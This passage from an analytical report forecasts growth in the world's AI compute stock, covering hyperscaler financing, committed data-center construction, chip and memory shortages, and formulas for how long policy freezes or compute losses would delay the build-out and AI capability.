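Partly for that reason, SemiAnalysis's November cuts were much smaller in silicon area than in dollars. It lowered its forecast of chip spending in 2030 by 40%, to $923 billion, but its forecast of the total silicon area in those chips by only 15%. For 2028 it expects spending to grow 21% and silicon area to grow 80%, so the spending figures greatly understate the growth of compute. Silicon area also tends to understate it, since newer chips usually do more arithmetic per square millimeter.

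### How companies pay for it

Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for construction from the money their businesses brought in. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the cash that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle generate from operations and to their spending on property and equipment, using company filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If these trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or between the second and fourth quarters depending on the starting date used for the cash flow trend.

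On these trends, Oracle's spending had already passed its cash flow by June, and Amazon's was reaching that point. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. The five companies' combined spending had already overtaken their combined cash flow by the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

Companies that pass this point have to use savings or raise money from outside to keep expanding. All five are still profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its working life, while the cash goes out at once. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by issuing shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. The credit rating agency S&P expects all five companies and SpaceX to spend more than they bring in during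 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, adds that the companies increasingly use leases, joint ventures and separate companies set up to hold a project's debt, which makes their real obligations harder to see.

Smaller companies are more exposed to financing problems. Patel estimates that data center developers other than the largest cloud companies account for nearly half of construction, and that few of them can borrow unless one of those cloud companies has agreed to rent the site. Some newer cloud companies pay almost 15% interest on unsecured bonds. Chip suppliers have helped with financing. Nvidia supports some projects in return for a share of revenue, and Broadcom lets Anthropic pay for chips in installments. Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was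 unlikely to be the first constraint on compute for frontier AI developers.

By November lenders and shareholders had become more cautious. SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts mainly because growth in AI companies' new revenue slowed in the third quarter and financing became tighter, especially for projects without a large cloud company behind them. US election results, which delayed some data centers, mattered less, so investors' caution lowered the forecast more than new restrictions did. SemiAnalysis still expects spending on AI chips to rise 60%, from $392 billion in 2026 to $627 billion in 2027, whereas its earlier forecast implied that spending would nearly double.

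### How much is already committed

How much a new policy could still change depends mainly on how much of the planned capacity is already under construction. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimated on November 1 that the 20 leading US states would add 33.8 GW in 2027 and that about three quarters of it was under construction. That leaves 8 or 9 GW not yet begun.

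The proportions are reversed for 2028, when Barkin and colleagues forecast 62.2 GW of new US capacity, most of it not started. Developers had not begun work on about 93% of the 43.5 GW forecast for 13 states, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis深度：11月选举如何影响算力增量？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same analysis. By the combined figures, construction had begun on a little over a third of the US capacity due in 2027 and 2028.

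Policy can still affect a site under construction. Google's Goodnight campus in Texas, which should become the world's largest in late 2027, still lacked the permit for its main power plant in November and had approval only for temporary power. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis delayed 5.8 GW of US capacity in its forecast because of the election results. That capacity had been due between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the change came two weeks after Barkin and colleagues called 2027 "largely locked in". Even if all 5.8 GW had been due in 2027, about 44 of the 50 GW forecast for the world would remain.

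Equipment orders and leases commit companies further ahead than construction does, but they don't tie the compute to one place. A large electrical transformer now takes about two and a half years to arrive, so developers must already have ordered many of those they need for 2028. If a government blocks one site, the owner may be able to use the equipment at another, or the manufacturer can give the owner's place in the queue to the next buyer. A binding lease obliges the tenant to pay, but the site still needs its permits.

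Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less (Epoch AI, 2025), so those aiming to finish one in late 2028 have to start by the end of 2026 or soon after. The investment bank UBS estimated that about 30% of the US capacity planned for 2028 was at risk of a pause (Sean, 2026, *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing*). A restriction adopted in early 2027 would come too late to stop most of that year's growth, but it could still delay much of the US capacity planned for 2028 if it lasted many months and developers could not move their projects elsewhere.

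## Why forecasters take the trend as the default, and what could end it

Construction records are little help in forecasting capacity after 2028, because developers have not started building most of it. Forecasters who need a figure for 2029 or 2030 usually assume recent growth will continue, then ask what might interrupt it. So far this has worked better than predicting a slowdown. But companies now spend so much on AI that growth at the recent rate is unlikely to last far into the 2030s, whatever governments do.

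### The case for extrapolation

The longest record of growth in AI compute covers training runs. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1× a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Records of the world's stock of AI compute are much shorter. Epoch AI's growth estimate for Nvidia chips, 2.3× a year, starts in 2019. The compute used in training runs can grow faster than the stock for a long time, because developers can put a larger share of the world's chips into one run. The fifteen years of steady growth in training compute are therefore only indirect evidence about the stock.

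A trend is easier to trust when its causes are known and can be checked separately. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, split the growth of compute into two factors. Compute per dollar has improved about 1.5× a year for six decades, and spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5× a year for one:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar = 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.8× a year

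That is close to the rate at which the largest training runs have grown, 4× a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 70% of the growth. If spending stopped rising, the compute that companies add each year would still grow, but only about 1.5× a year.

More recent figures for the whole market are similar. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital expenditure about 70% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of about 2.2× a year, not far below the 2.5× growth in chip sales.

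Companies have also committed to adding capacity. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data centers will reach at least 10 gigawatts (GW) in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Several governments are helping to pay for new capacity too.

### AI 2027's compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Its compute supplement, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the world's stock to reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, up from 10 million in March 2025. Dean built the growth rate from two trends:

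1.35 (chip efficiency) × 1.65 (chip production) ≈ 2.25× a year

Chip efficiency here means arithmetic per square millimeter of silicon. Dean took the growth rate of 1.35× a year from Epoch AI's historical trend and checked it against Nvidia's plans. Nvidia's Rubin chip should do about six times as much arithmetic as an H100 with about 2.4 times as much silicon, or about 2.5 times as much per square millimeter. Over three years, that works out to 1.35× a year.

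To forecast chip production, Dean looked for the slowest step. Suppliers had expanded advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory about 2.5× in 2024 but planned for only about 1.6× a year afterward. Dean expected them to beat those plans and double output every year, then divided that growth rate by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. Dean expected the supply of silicon wafers to limit growth only after 2027, when growth in chip production would slow to 1.25× a year. With efficiency still improving 1.35× a year, growth in compute production would then slow to about 1.7× a year.

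Dean's unit is nearly the same as Epoch AI's, so the figures for 2025 can be compared directly:

| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million sold |
| Added in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 13.3 million sold |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Power needed at the end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW |

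Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was 10% below the compute sold and about 12% above the compute running, assuming installation takes one quarter. Both gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. But the forecast came this close because two errors partly canceled out. Dean started from too large a stock and expected it to grow 2.1× in 2025, when it tripled.

The forecast for the end of 2026 was 40 million H100e, which required sales of only about 20 million during the year, or 1.5 times the 2025 total. Epoch AI estimates that sales have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, so the world has very likely passed 40 million already. To reach 100 million by the end of 2027, sales would have to double in both 2026 and 2027.

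Dean was much less accurate on cost. Dean forecast AI data center spending of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. Power needs were also about twice what Dean expected. The build-out is therefore closer to its financial and electrical limits than the forecast implied, even though the amount of compute is roughly what Dean forecast.

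### CSET's forecast of a slowdown

In 2022 CSET, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, predicted in *AI and Compute* that growth in AI compute would soon slow. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that popularized deep learning, or about 5.3× growth a year. CSET thought this pace could not last long and might already have ended, because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused bottlenecks among the many processors needed to train them. CSET considered it "almost certain" that developers could not manage all three problems well enough to keep up the pace.

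Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, which is not clearly different from the earlier rate. Companies largely overcame the obstacles to this growth by spending more. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, and the largest AI supercomputers now link more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars.

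CSET may still be partly right, since the largest training runs seem to have grown more slowly since early 2025. But a slowdown three years late makes a big difference, because compute growing 5× a year increases 125-fold in that time. CSET had also used its forecast to advise governments to focus on attracting and training researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute.

The forecast failed because CSET underestimated how much companies would pay to get around the obstacles. Anyone who now predicts a slowdown has to explain why companies won't pay enough to get around the obstacles this time.

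### Longer lead times

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow because larger projects take longer. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they prefer to pay for it in steps and look at the returns before each new step. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. If investors wait for results, the time from planning a project to deploying a model limits how fast compute can grow. This lead time rises with the size of the investment:

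| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Major upgrades to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

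Epoch AI estimated from this table that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, and these delays accumulate. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate its compute would be worth a trillion dollars by about 2030, but longer lead times would push that date back by some five years.

Epoch AI raised several objections to its own argument. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, although a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and better forecasts of what a model will earn would let investors commit sooner. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Epoch AI mostly puts it at a year per tenfold increase, but in one place at eight months, and considers four months plausible.

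OpenAI shows no sign of this slowdown yet. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. One reason may be that it rents its data centers, so its landlords can start building once they have a lease, without waiting to see how the next model sells. The argument for a slowdown is stronger for chip factories, which take the longest to build and supply every developer.

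### Shortages of silicon and memory

Chip factories were already limiting the growth of AI compute by early 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article published that March, named TSMC's N3 production lines as perhaps the biggest constraint on AI chips. These lines had mostly made processors for phones and personal computers, but in 2026 all the main families of AI chips were moving to N3, including those of Nvidia, Google and Amazon. TSMC was late to expand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's capital expenditure did not exceed its previous peak until 2025. It now lacks cleanroom space, the dust-free area that chipmaking equipment needs, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for two more years.

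Until new factories open, AI companies can get more N3 wafers mainly by displacing other customers. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave few wafers to take from other customers after that. Diverting wafers from phones wouldn't add much in the short run either. Moving a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers to AI in 2026 would yield about 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7 chips, or roughly 3.5 million H100e. That is about a tenth of what the AI industry would add in 2026 if sales grew 2.5×.

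Memory is scarce for a similar reason. High-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and each new generation of AI chips carries more of it. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that it can be more profitable to make than high-bandwidth memory, which gives manufacturers less reason to switch production to AI. A 10% fall in sales of phones, computers and other consumer devices would free only about 3% of the world's memory supply.

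These shortages probably limit growth in 2026 and 2027 more than in later years, because high prices pay for new factories. Advanced packaging, which Dean expected to be one of the main limits through 2027, was becoming less scarce by March 2026. TSMC planned record capital expenditure for the year, and by November SemiAnalysis expected high-bandwidth memory to get cheaper. Wafers ran short before 2028, which Dean had not expected, but compute has still grown faster than the 2.25× in the forecast.

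### The limit on spending

A shortage of money would be harder to fix than a shortage that more factories could solve. Epoch AI estimates that capital expenditure of $1 trillion a year on AI is almost 1% of world output and about 3% of the US economy. If it grew 70% a year, it would reach about 5% of today's world output in three years and more than 8% in four. Spending could grow that much only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. Otherwise, growth in spending will have to slow by about 2030.

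Compute would keep growing for some time after that. Suppose sales grew 2.5× a year through 2027, bringing the stock to 137 million H100e, and spending then stayed flat. If each dollar bought 1.3 to 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, the stock would still grow by 80–90% in 2028. The growth rate would keep falling in later years.

### Whether growth to 2030 is feasible

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the inputs to frontier AI can keep growing exponentially until around 2030. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. It covers compute for individual models, not the world's total stock, but large training runs need many of the same chips and power plants.

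Bengio and colleagues estimated that the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 GW of power in 2030 and that the United States could probably support runs of about 10 GW. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, but large AI companies can keep growing in the meantime by taking a bigger share of the chips that existing factories make. Investment was the main uncertainty, and if it fell, the growth of training compute would slow substantially.

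Two of the report's figures for growth in training compute by 2030 are hard to reconcile. In the summary, compute grows 125-fold without reaching hard limits on energy, chips or data, which is only about 2.6× a year over five years. In the main text, the current growth of 5× a year would give about 3,000-fold by then. The 3,000-fold figure extends the trend, while the 125-fold figure is closer to a test of what is possible, so the summary supports continued growth at 5× less strongly than a quick reading suggests.

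The report also includes four scenarios that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, considers plausible: AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. In the first two, compute becomes harder to get or investors lose interest. The historical comparison for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then leveled off at about 500 knots.

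### The share of compute that frontier developers use

Frontier developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total as long as other users hold a large share of that total. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers combined used less than half.

These shares have been rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5× in 2025 and Anthropic's grew 5.7×, from about 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million. Anthropic's 2024 figure relies on press reports of its cloud spending, and Epoch AI's interval for it runs from 145,000 to 298,000. Dean had also expected the leaders to outgrow the market, with the leading company's share of world compute rising from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025.

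To show how long this can continue, Epoch AI gave an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow 4× a year while the world's stock grows 3×. Their share is then multiplied by 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33, every year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share is 27% after one year, 36% after two and 47% after three. It reaches about 84% after five years and would pass 100%, which is impossible, after five and a half. The time left is shorter if the world's stock grows more slowly or if other frontier developers grow as fast as these two:

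| Who grows 4× a year | Starting share | Growth of the world's stock | Years until the share would reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 3× | 5.6 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 2.5× | 3.4 |
| The top five developers | 38% | 3× | 3.4 |
| The top five developers | 38% | 2.5× | 2.1 |

In practice the leaders would have to slow down earlier, because other companies hold much of the remaining compute under long contracts, and Google and Meta need a lot of theirs for advertising and recommendations. If all five kept growing at 4× a year from the end of 2025, they would run out of available compute between early 2028 and mid-2029.

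The latest data suggest that the leaders are still pulling ahead. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, especially because the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% by May.

Once frontier developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the industry would have to triple its capital expenditure annually to keep the total growing 4× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would be spending more than $9 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of today's world output. Without a huge economic boom, compute growth at the leading developers will probably slow within a few years, even if no government restricts it. They could still train better models, since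 their chips and methods would keep improving.

### What a baseline is for

The default trajectory of compute is a baseline, an estimate of what would happen without the policy under study. It includes the effects of existing export controls and subsidies, but no new policy aimed at changing that trajectory. Researchers measure a policy's effect as the difference between the baseline and the actual outcome, so any error in the baseline carries over into the estimated effect.

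Suppose the industry adds 33 million H100e in 2026, several governments restrict data centers early in 2027, and the industry adds 58 million that year. Growth of 2.5× would have given 83 million, so the restrictions seem to have prevented 25 million, or 30%. But if shortages and cautious lenders would have held growth to 1.9× anyway, the industry would have added about 63 million without the restrictions. In that case the restrictions prevented only about 5 million, or 8%, and the first estimate was five times too high.

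SemiAnalysis cut its forecast in November mostly because revenue growth slowed and financing tightened, but people could easily mistake the US elections, which took place shortly before, for the main cause.

A baseline that is too low leads people to make the opposite mistake and underestimate a policy's effect. If a government had limited the growth of training compute to 3× a year from 2022, someone relying on CSET's forecast might have concluded that the rule changed little. But training compute kept growing about 5× a year, so after three years the rule would have cut the largest runs to about a fifth of the compute they would otherwise have used.

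Prices can help identify the cause of a slowdown. A chip shortage should make both chips and rented computing time more expensive, while weaker demand from AI companies should make both cheaper. If permits are holding back growth, space in finished data centers should become expensive while chips pile up uninstalled. Publishing the baseline as a range before a policy takes effect also helps keep anyone from choosing a convenient one afterward.

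A reasonable range for growth in annual compute additions in 2027 is 2× to 2.5×, because most of the year's US capacity is already under construction. By 2029 the range is much wider. Additions might still grow about 2.5× a year if AI revenue keeps pace with spending, but only 1.3× to 1.5× if spending levels off. If a compute cap took effect that year, growth could slow sharply for reasons unrelated to the cap.

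## How long a cut of a given size delays the build-out

A policy that removes part of the world's AI compute also delays its growth, and the length of that delay is often easier to interpret than the percentage removed. Converting the percentage to a delay requires only a growth rate, and 2.5× a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, is a reasonable one to use throughout. At that rate, the industry makes up a 10% loss of its stock in about six weeks. These results apply only to compute. The effect on AI capability also depends on progress in methods.

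### One-time losses

If the stock grows by a factor of g every year, it multiplies by g^t in t years. Suppose that an event destroys part of the stock and leaves a fraction f, after which growth resumes at the old rate. The stock is back to its previous size after T years, where f × g^T = 1. Solving for T gives the delay:

delay in years = ln(1/f) ÷ ln g

Every later milestone then comes T years late. Halving the stock delays the build-out by ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.76 years, or about 9 months. Each further halving adds another 9 months, so removing three quarters of the stock delays it by 18 months. Removing 90% delays it by about 2.5 years.

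Most policies would have far smaller effects. If the stock of compute grows 2.5× a year, the last year's additions make up 60% of it, so losing a tenth of those additions lowers the stock by 6%. The delay is ln(1/0.94) ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.068 years, or about 25 days. In 2026, a tenth of the additions would be roughly 3.3 million H100e if sales grew 2.5×, which is nearly twice as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

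Even 25 days may overstate the delay, because the formula assumes that a loss also lowers later additions in proportion. This makes sense if the event damages chip factories or the revenue that pays for new chips. If it only destroys chips, the factories can still deliver as many the next year as they would have otherwise, and the delay shrinks. For example, if a stock of 1 would have grown to 2.5 in a year through additions of 1.5, losing half of it at the start still leaves 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 at the end of the year. That is 20% below the default trajectory, or about three months behind. A year later, the stock is 8% below, or about one month behind.

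If additions stay permanently a tenth below their default level but still grow 2.5× a year, the stock ends up 10% lower and stays about six weeks late. The delay doesn't get longer, because the stock grows as fast as before.

Slower installation works the same way. A rule that adds three months to every project delays the working stock by three months, however long the rule stays in force. Companies can also gain time by installing chips faster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery. By late 2025, according to Epoch AI, that had fallen to weeks.

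### Slower growth

A lower growth rate causes a delay that gets longer every year. If policy lowers growth from g to h, the delay after n years is:

delay = n × (1 − ln h ÷ ln g)

Each year that the world's stock of compute grows 1.5× instead of 2.5× delays the build-out by almost 7 months. After 16 months of this slower growth, the delay is the same as if half the stock had been lost at once. A tenfold increase takes 5.7 years at 1.5× instead of 2.5 years at 2.5×.

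Three years of growth at 2× a year instead of 2.5× delays the build-out by about 9 months, the same as halving the stock. A rule that slows the growth of chip production can therefore delay the build-out more in the long run than suddenly destroying millions of chips, provided the rule lasts and the industry can't get around it.

These figures refer to growth in the stock, but a law would more likely limit growth in sales, and that limit would take longer to have the same effect. For the stock to grow only 1.5× in the first year, annual additions would have to fall from their current level of 0.6 times the starting stock to 0.5 times. If additions grew 1.5× a year from their current level, the stock would grow 1.9× in the first year and reach ten times its starting size after 4.4 years.

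### Three kinds of freeze

A freeze can apply to spending, to annual additions or to new chips altogether. Starting from a stock of 1 and additions of 0.6 in the past year, and ignoring the retirement of old chips, the paths are:

| Path | Stock after 1 year | Stock after 3 years | Delay after 3 years | Time to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default growth of 2.5× | 2.5 | 15.6 | None | 2.5 years |
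| Growth of 1.5× | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Spending fixed, chips improve 30% a year | 1.8 | 4.1 | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| Additions fixed | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 years | 15 years |
| No new chips | 1 | 1 | 3 years | Never |

With additions fixed, the stock grows by 0.6 a year and takes 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 years to go from 1 to 10. With spending fixed, additions rise 30% a year because each dollar buys more compute. Additions are 0.78 in the first year, 1.01 in the second and 2.9 in the sixth, when the stock passes 10. After three years, the delays from the two freezes differ by only about five months, so the choice between them matters mainly if the freeze is meant to last. Under any of these freezes, the leading developers could keep growing for a time by taking a larger share of the world's compute.

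The result for fixed spending depends on how fast chips improve. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has improved 32% a year since the early 2010s, doubling about every 2.5 years. The price per H100e fell at almost the same rate from Nvidia's H100 to its B200 two years later. But in a newer analysis weighted by buyers' spending, Epoch AI finds a gain of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, a tenfold increase under fixed spending would take about 4.5 years.

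The 49% figure can't simply replace the 30%, because the newer analysis measures performance as a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, rather than in H100e. On that measure, Nvidia's GB300 offers about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200, but it is slightly worse value if you count only 8-bit operations, as H100e does.

A freeze on all data center spending, including buildings and power equipment, would slow growth more. The cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity has recently risen about 22% a year, while the compute it holds has grown 1.4× a year, so compute per dollar has improved about 15% a year. At that rate, tenfold growth would take nearly eight years. It would probably take less time, because prices might well stop rising once a freeze removed the pressure on suppliers.

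Chips also improve in jumps. Epoch AI estimates that chips bought in 2024 performed 23% better per dollar than those bought in 2023, and that chips bought in 2025 performed 91% better per dollar than those bought in 2024. At those rates, the stock could grow by anywhere from about 74% to 115% in the first year of a spending freeze, depending on whether a new generation had just come on sale. Someone evaluating the policy after one year could easily think it was strong or weak when the difference was due to the product cycle.

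Even if the power supply were frozen, compute could still grow, because owners could replace old chips with newer ones that do more arithmetic for the same electricity. Leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that pace, a fixed power supply could support ten times as much compute after six or seven years, but only if owners had replaced nearly all their hardware by then. A ban on new data centers that lets owners upgrade existing ones is therefore much weaker than a ban on new chips.

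### When old chips wear out

Retirements hardly affect the default trajectory, but they matter a lot in a long freeze. If every chip lasts six years and the industry adds 0.6 times the starting stock each year, the stock can never exceed 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 times its starting size. Reaching tenfold at that rate would require chips that last almost 17 years. The 15-year figure shows how slow linear growth is, but it is not a realistic forecast because it ignores retirements.

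Before ChatGPT, large cloud companies typically assumed a lifespan of six years, AFP (2025) reported, and some investors think such estimates are too long. But Google has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization, according to Fortune (2025). The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, as the blogger Sean Goedecke notes. Both companies have an interest in long-lived chips, but their statements show that age alone doesn't force a chip out of service after five or six years.

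Owners may scrap working chips for economic reasons. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that when electricity is scarce, an old chip can become uneconomical because a new one would earn several times as much from the same power. This incentive would remain under a freeze on spending or construction, but would largely disappear if nobody could buy new chips. Old chips would then probably become more valuable, and owners would run them until they broke. If all chips failed at exactly six years, a complete halt would shrink the stock by 16% after four years, 40% after five and 100% after six.

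Chip retirements matter much less under a spending freeze. If chips last six years, the stock still grows tenfold in about six years, because the better chips that replace the original stock provide many times its compute.

Developers also stop using chips for frontier training well before owners scrap them. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Newer chips kept arriving during the period it studied, so developers might well train on old chips for longer during a freeze.

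### Why early action has a larger effect

Most of the stock is always recent, so a fixed number of chips quickly becomes a small share of it. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year from 2025, the delay formula gives these results for a loss of 10 million H100e:

| Date of the loss | Share of the stock | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 50% | 9 months |
| End of 2026 | 19% | Under 3 months |
| End of 2027 | 7% | 1 month |

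The start date matters even more for a freeze. If governments fix annual additions at today's level, the stock takes 15 years to grow tenfold. If they wait a year, the stock is already 2.5 times as large and the industry is adding 1.5 times today's stock each year, so the stock reaches the same tenfold level six years from today. If they wait two years, it reaches that level three years from today, barely later than with no freeze. If they fix spending instead of additions, it takes 5.7 years from today with an immediate freeze, 3.9 with a one-year wait and 2.8 with a two-year wait.

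Exempting unfinished projects from a freeze has almost the same effect as delaying the freeze. Most of the US capacity due in 2027 is already under construction, so a freeze adopted early that year would have little effect before 2028 if it let builders finish their projects. By then the stock of compute could be two or three times as large, and annual additions would have risen too. How it treats unfinished projects is therefore one of the most important details of any freeze.

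### Results at 2× and 3×

Epoch AI's older growth estimates, 2.3× and 3.3× a year, make 2× and 3× reasonable alternatives to the running case. The results are:

| | 2× | 2.5× | 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from halving the stock | 12 months | 9 months | 7.6 months |
| Delay from removing 90% | 3.3 years | 2.5 years | 2.1 years |
| Delay from losing a tenth of one year's additions | 27 days | 25 days | 23 days |
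| Delay after three years of growth at 1.5× | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| Tenfold with spending fixed | 6.2 years | 5.7 years | 5.4 years |
| Tenfold with additions fixed | 18 years | 15 years | 13.5 years |

Faster growth shortens the delay from a one-time loss, but it lengthens the delay from holding growth down because the gap with the default trajectory widens more quickly. The delay in the one-tenth example hardly changes, since faster growth makes one year's additions a larger share of the stock but also shortens the time needed to recover a loss.

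The formulas assume a constant default growth rate, which becomes doubtful toward 2030. If spending levels off and growth falls to 1.5× a year without any new policy, losing half the stock would delay the build-out by 21 months instead of 9. But a permanent cap at 1.5× a year would then cause no further delay.

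## What slower compute growth would do to AI capability

A one-time loss of half the world's compute would delay the build-out by about nine months at recent growth rates. It would probably delay AI capability by only four to nine months, because researchers would keep finding methods that get more out of the remaining chips. The effect of a lasting freeze on new chips is much harder to estimate. It could delay a given capability by two years or ten, depending mainly on how much algorithmic progress slows when researchers get no new chips for experiments.

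### A hundredfold gain with and without new chips

Suppose that a developer's hardware grows 2.5× a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for any given result to a third each year. Genewein and colleagues use the same 3× for algorithmic progress, though they cite a newer estimate of 6×. Effective compute then grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5× a year, and a hundredfold gain takes ln 100 ÷ ln 7.5 = 2.3 years. If the hardware stops growing, the time depends on what happens to the methods:

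| Hardware | Algorithmic progress | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5× a year | 3× a year | 2.3 |
| Frozen | 3× a year, as before | 4.2 |
| Frozen | Half as fast (1.7× a year) | 8.4 |
| Frozen | A third as fast (1.4× a year) | 12.6 |

"Half as fast" means half the growth on a logarithmic scale, so a yearly factor of 3 becomes the square root of 3. If algorithms instead improve 6× a year, the times in every row are shorter and the range is somewhat narrower. At that rate, the hundredfold gain takes 1.7 years by default, 2.6 years if hardware is frozen, and 7.7 years if algorithmic progress also falls to a third of its speed.

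The range for a one-time loss comes from similar arithmetic. Halving the hardware halves effective compute, and a developer recovers the loss in ln 2 ÷ ln 7.5 = 0.34 years, or four months, if methods improve as before. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, methods gradually fall behind too, and the delay in capability grows to nine months, the same as the delay in hardware. Losing a tenth of one year's additions would delay capability by 11 to 25 days.

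### A model in which capability follows compute

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their capability by time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how slower compute growth would affect this trend.

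Their model has two parts. The first links the time horizon to effective compute, where C is the compute used for training and A is the gain from better methods:

time horizon = F(A × C)

The second part describes how methods improve, where E is the compute used for experiments and k is a constant:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

More experiments speed up progress, and λ measures by how much. Progress also gets harder as methods improve, because researchers find the easy improvements first, and β measures how quickly this happens. A can grow steadily only if E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate. That requires λ × growth of E = β × growth of A, so in the long run:

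growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Both compute and time horizons grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if F was a power law over that range, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective compute lengthened the time horizon by the same factor. If the exponent is γ, and if compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate g, then:

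growth rate of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

These rates are all logarithmic, so halving the growth of a developer's research compute, for example from 2.5× to about 1.6× a year, halves the growth of its models' time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The formula is less accurate for a freeze than for a slowdown. With g at zero, it implies that progress stops, whereas the underlying equation implies that progress continues more and more slowly, because researchers run the same number of experiments each year while improvements get harder to find. With β = 0.5, for example, methods that had been improving 3× a year would still improve 2.4× in the first year of a freeze. After three years they would have improved 7×, compared with 27× on the old trend, and a hundredfold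 gain would take about 16 years.

### Testing the model

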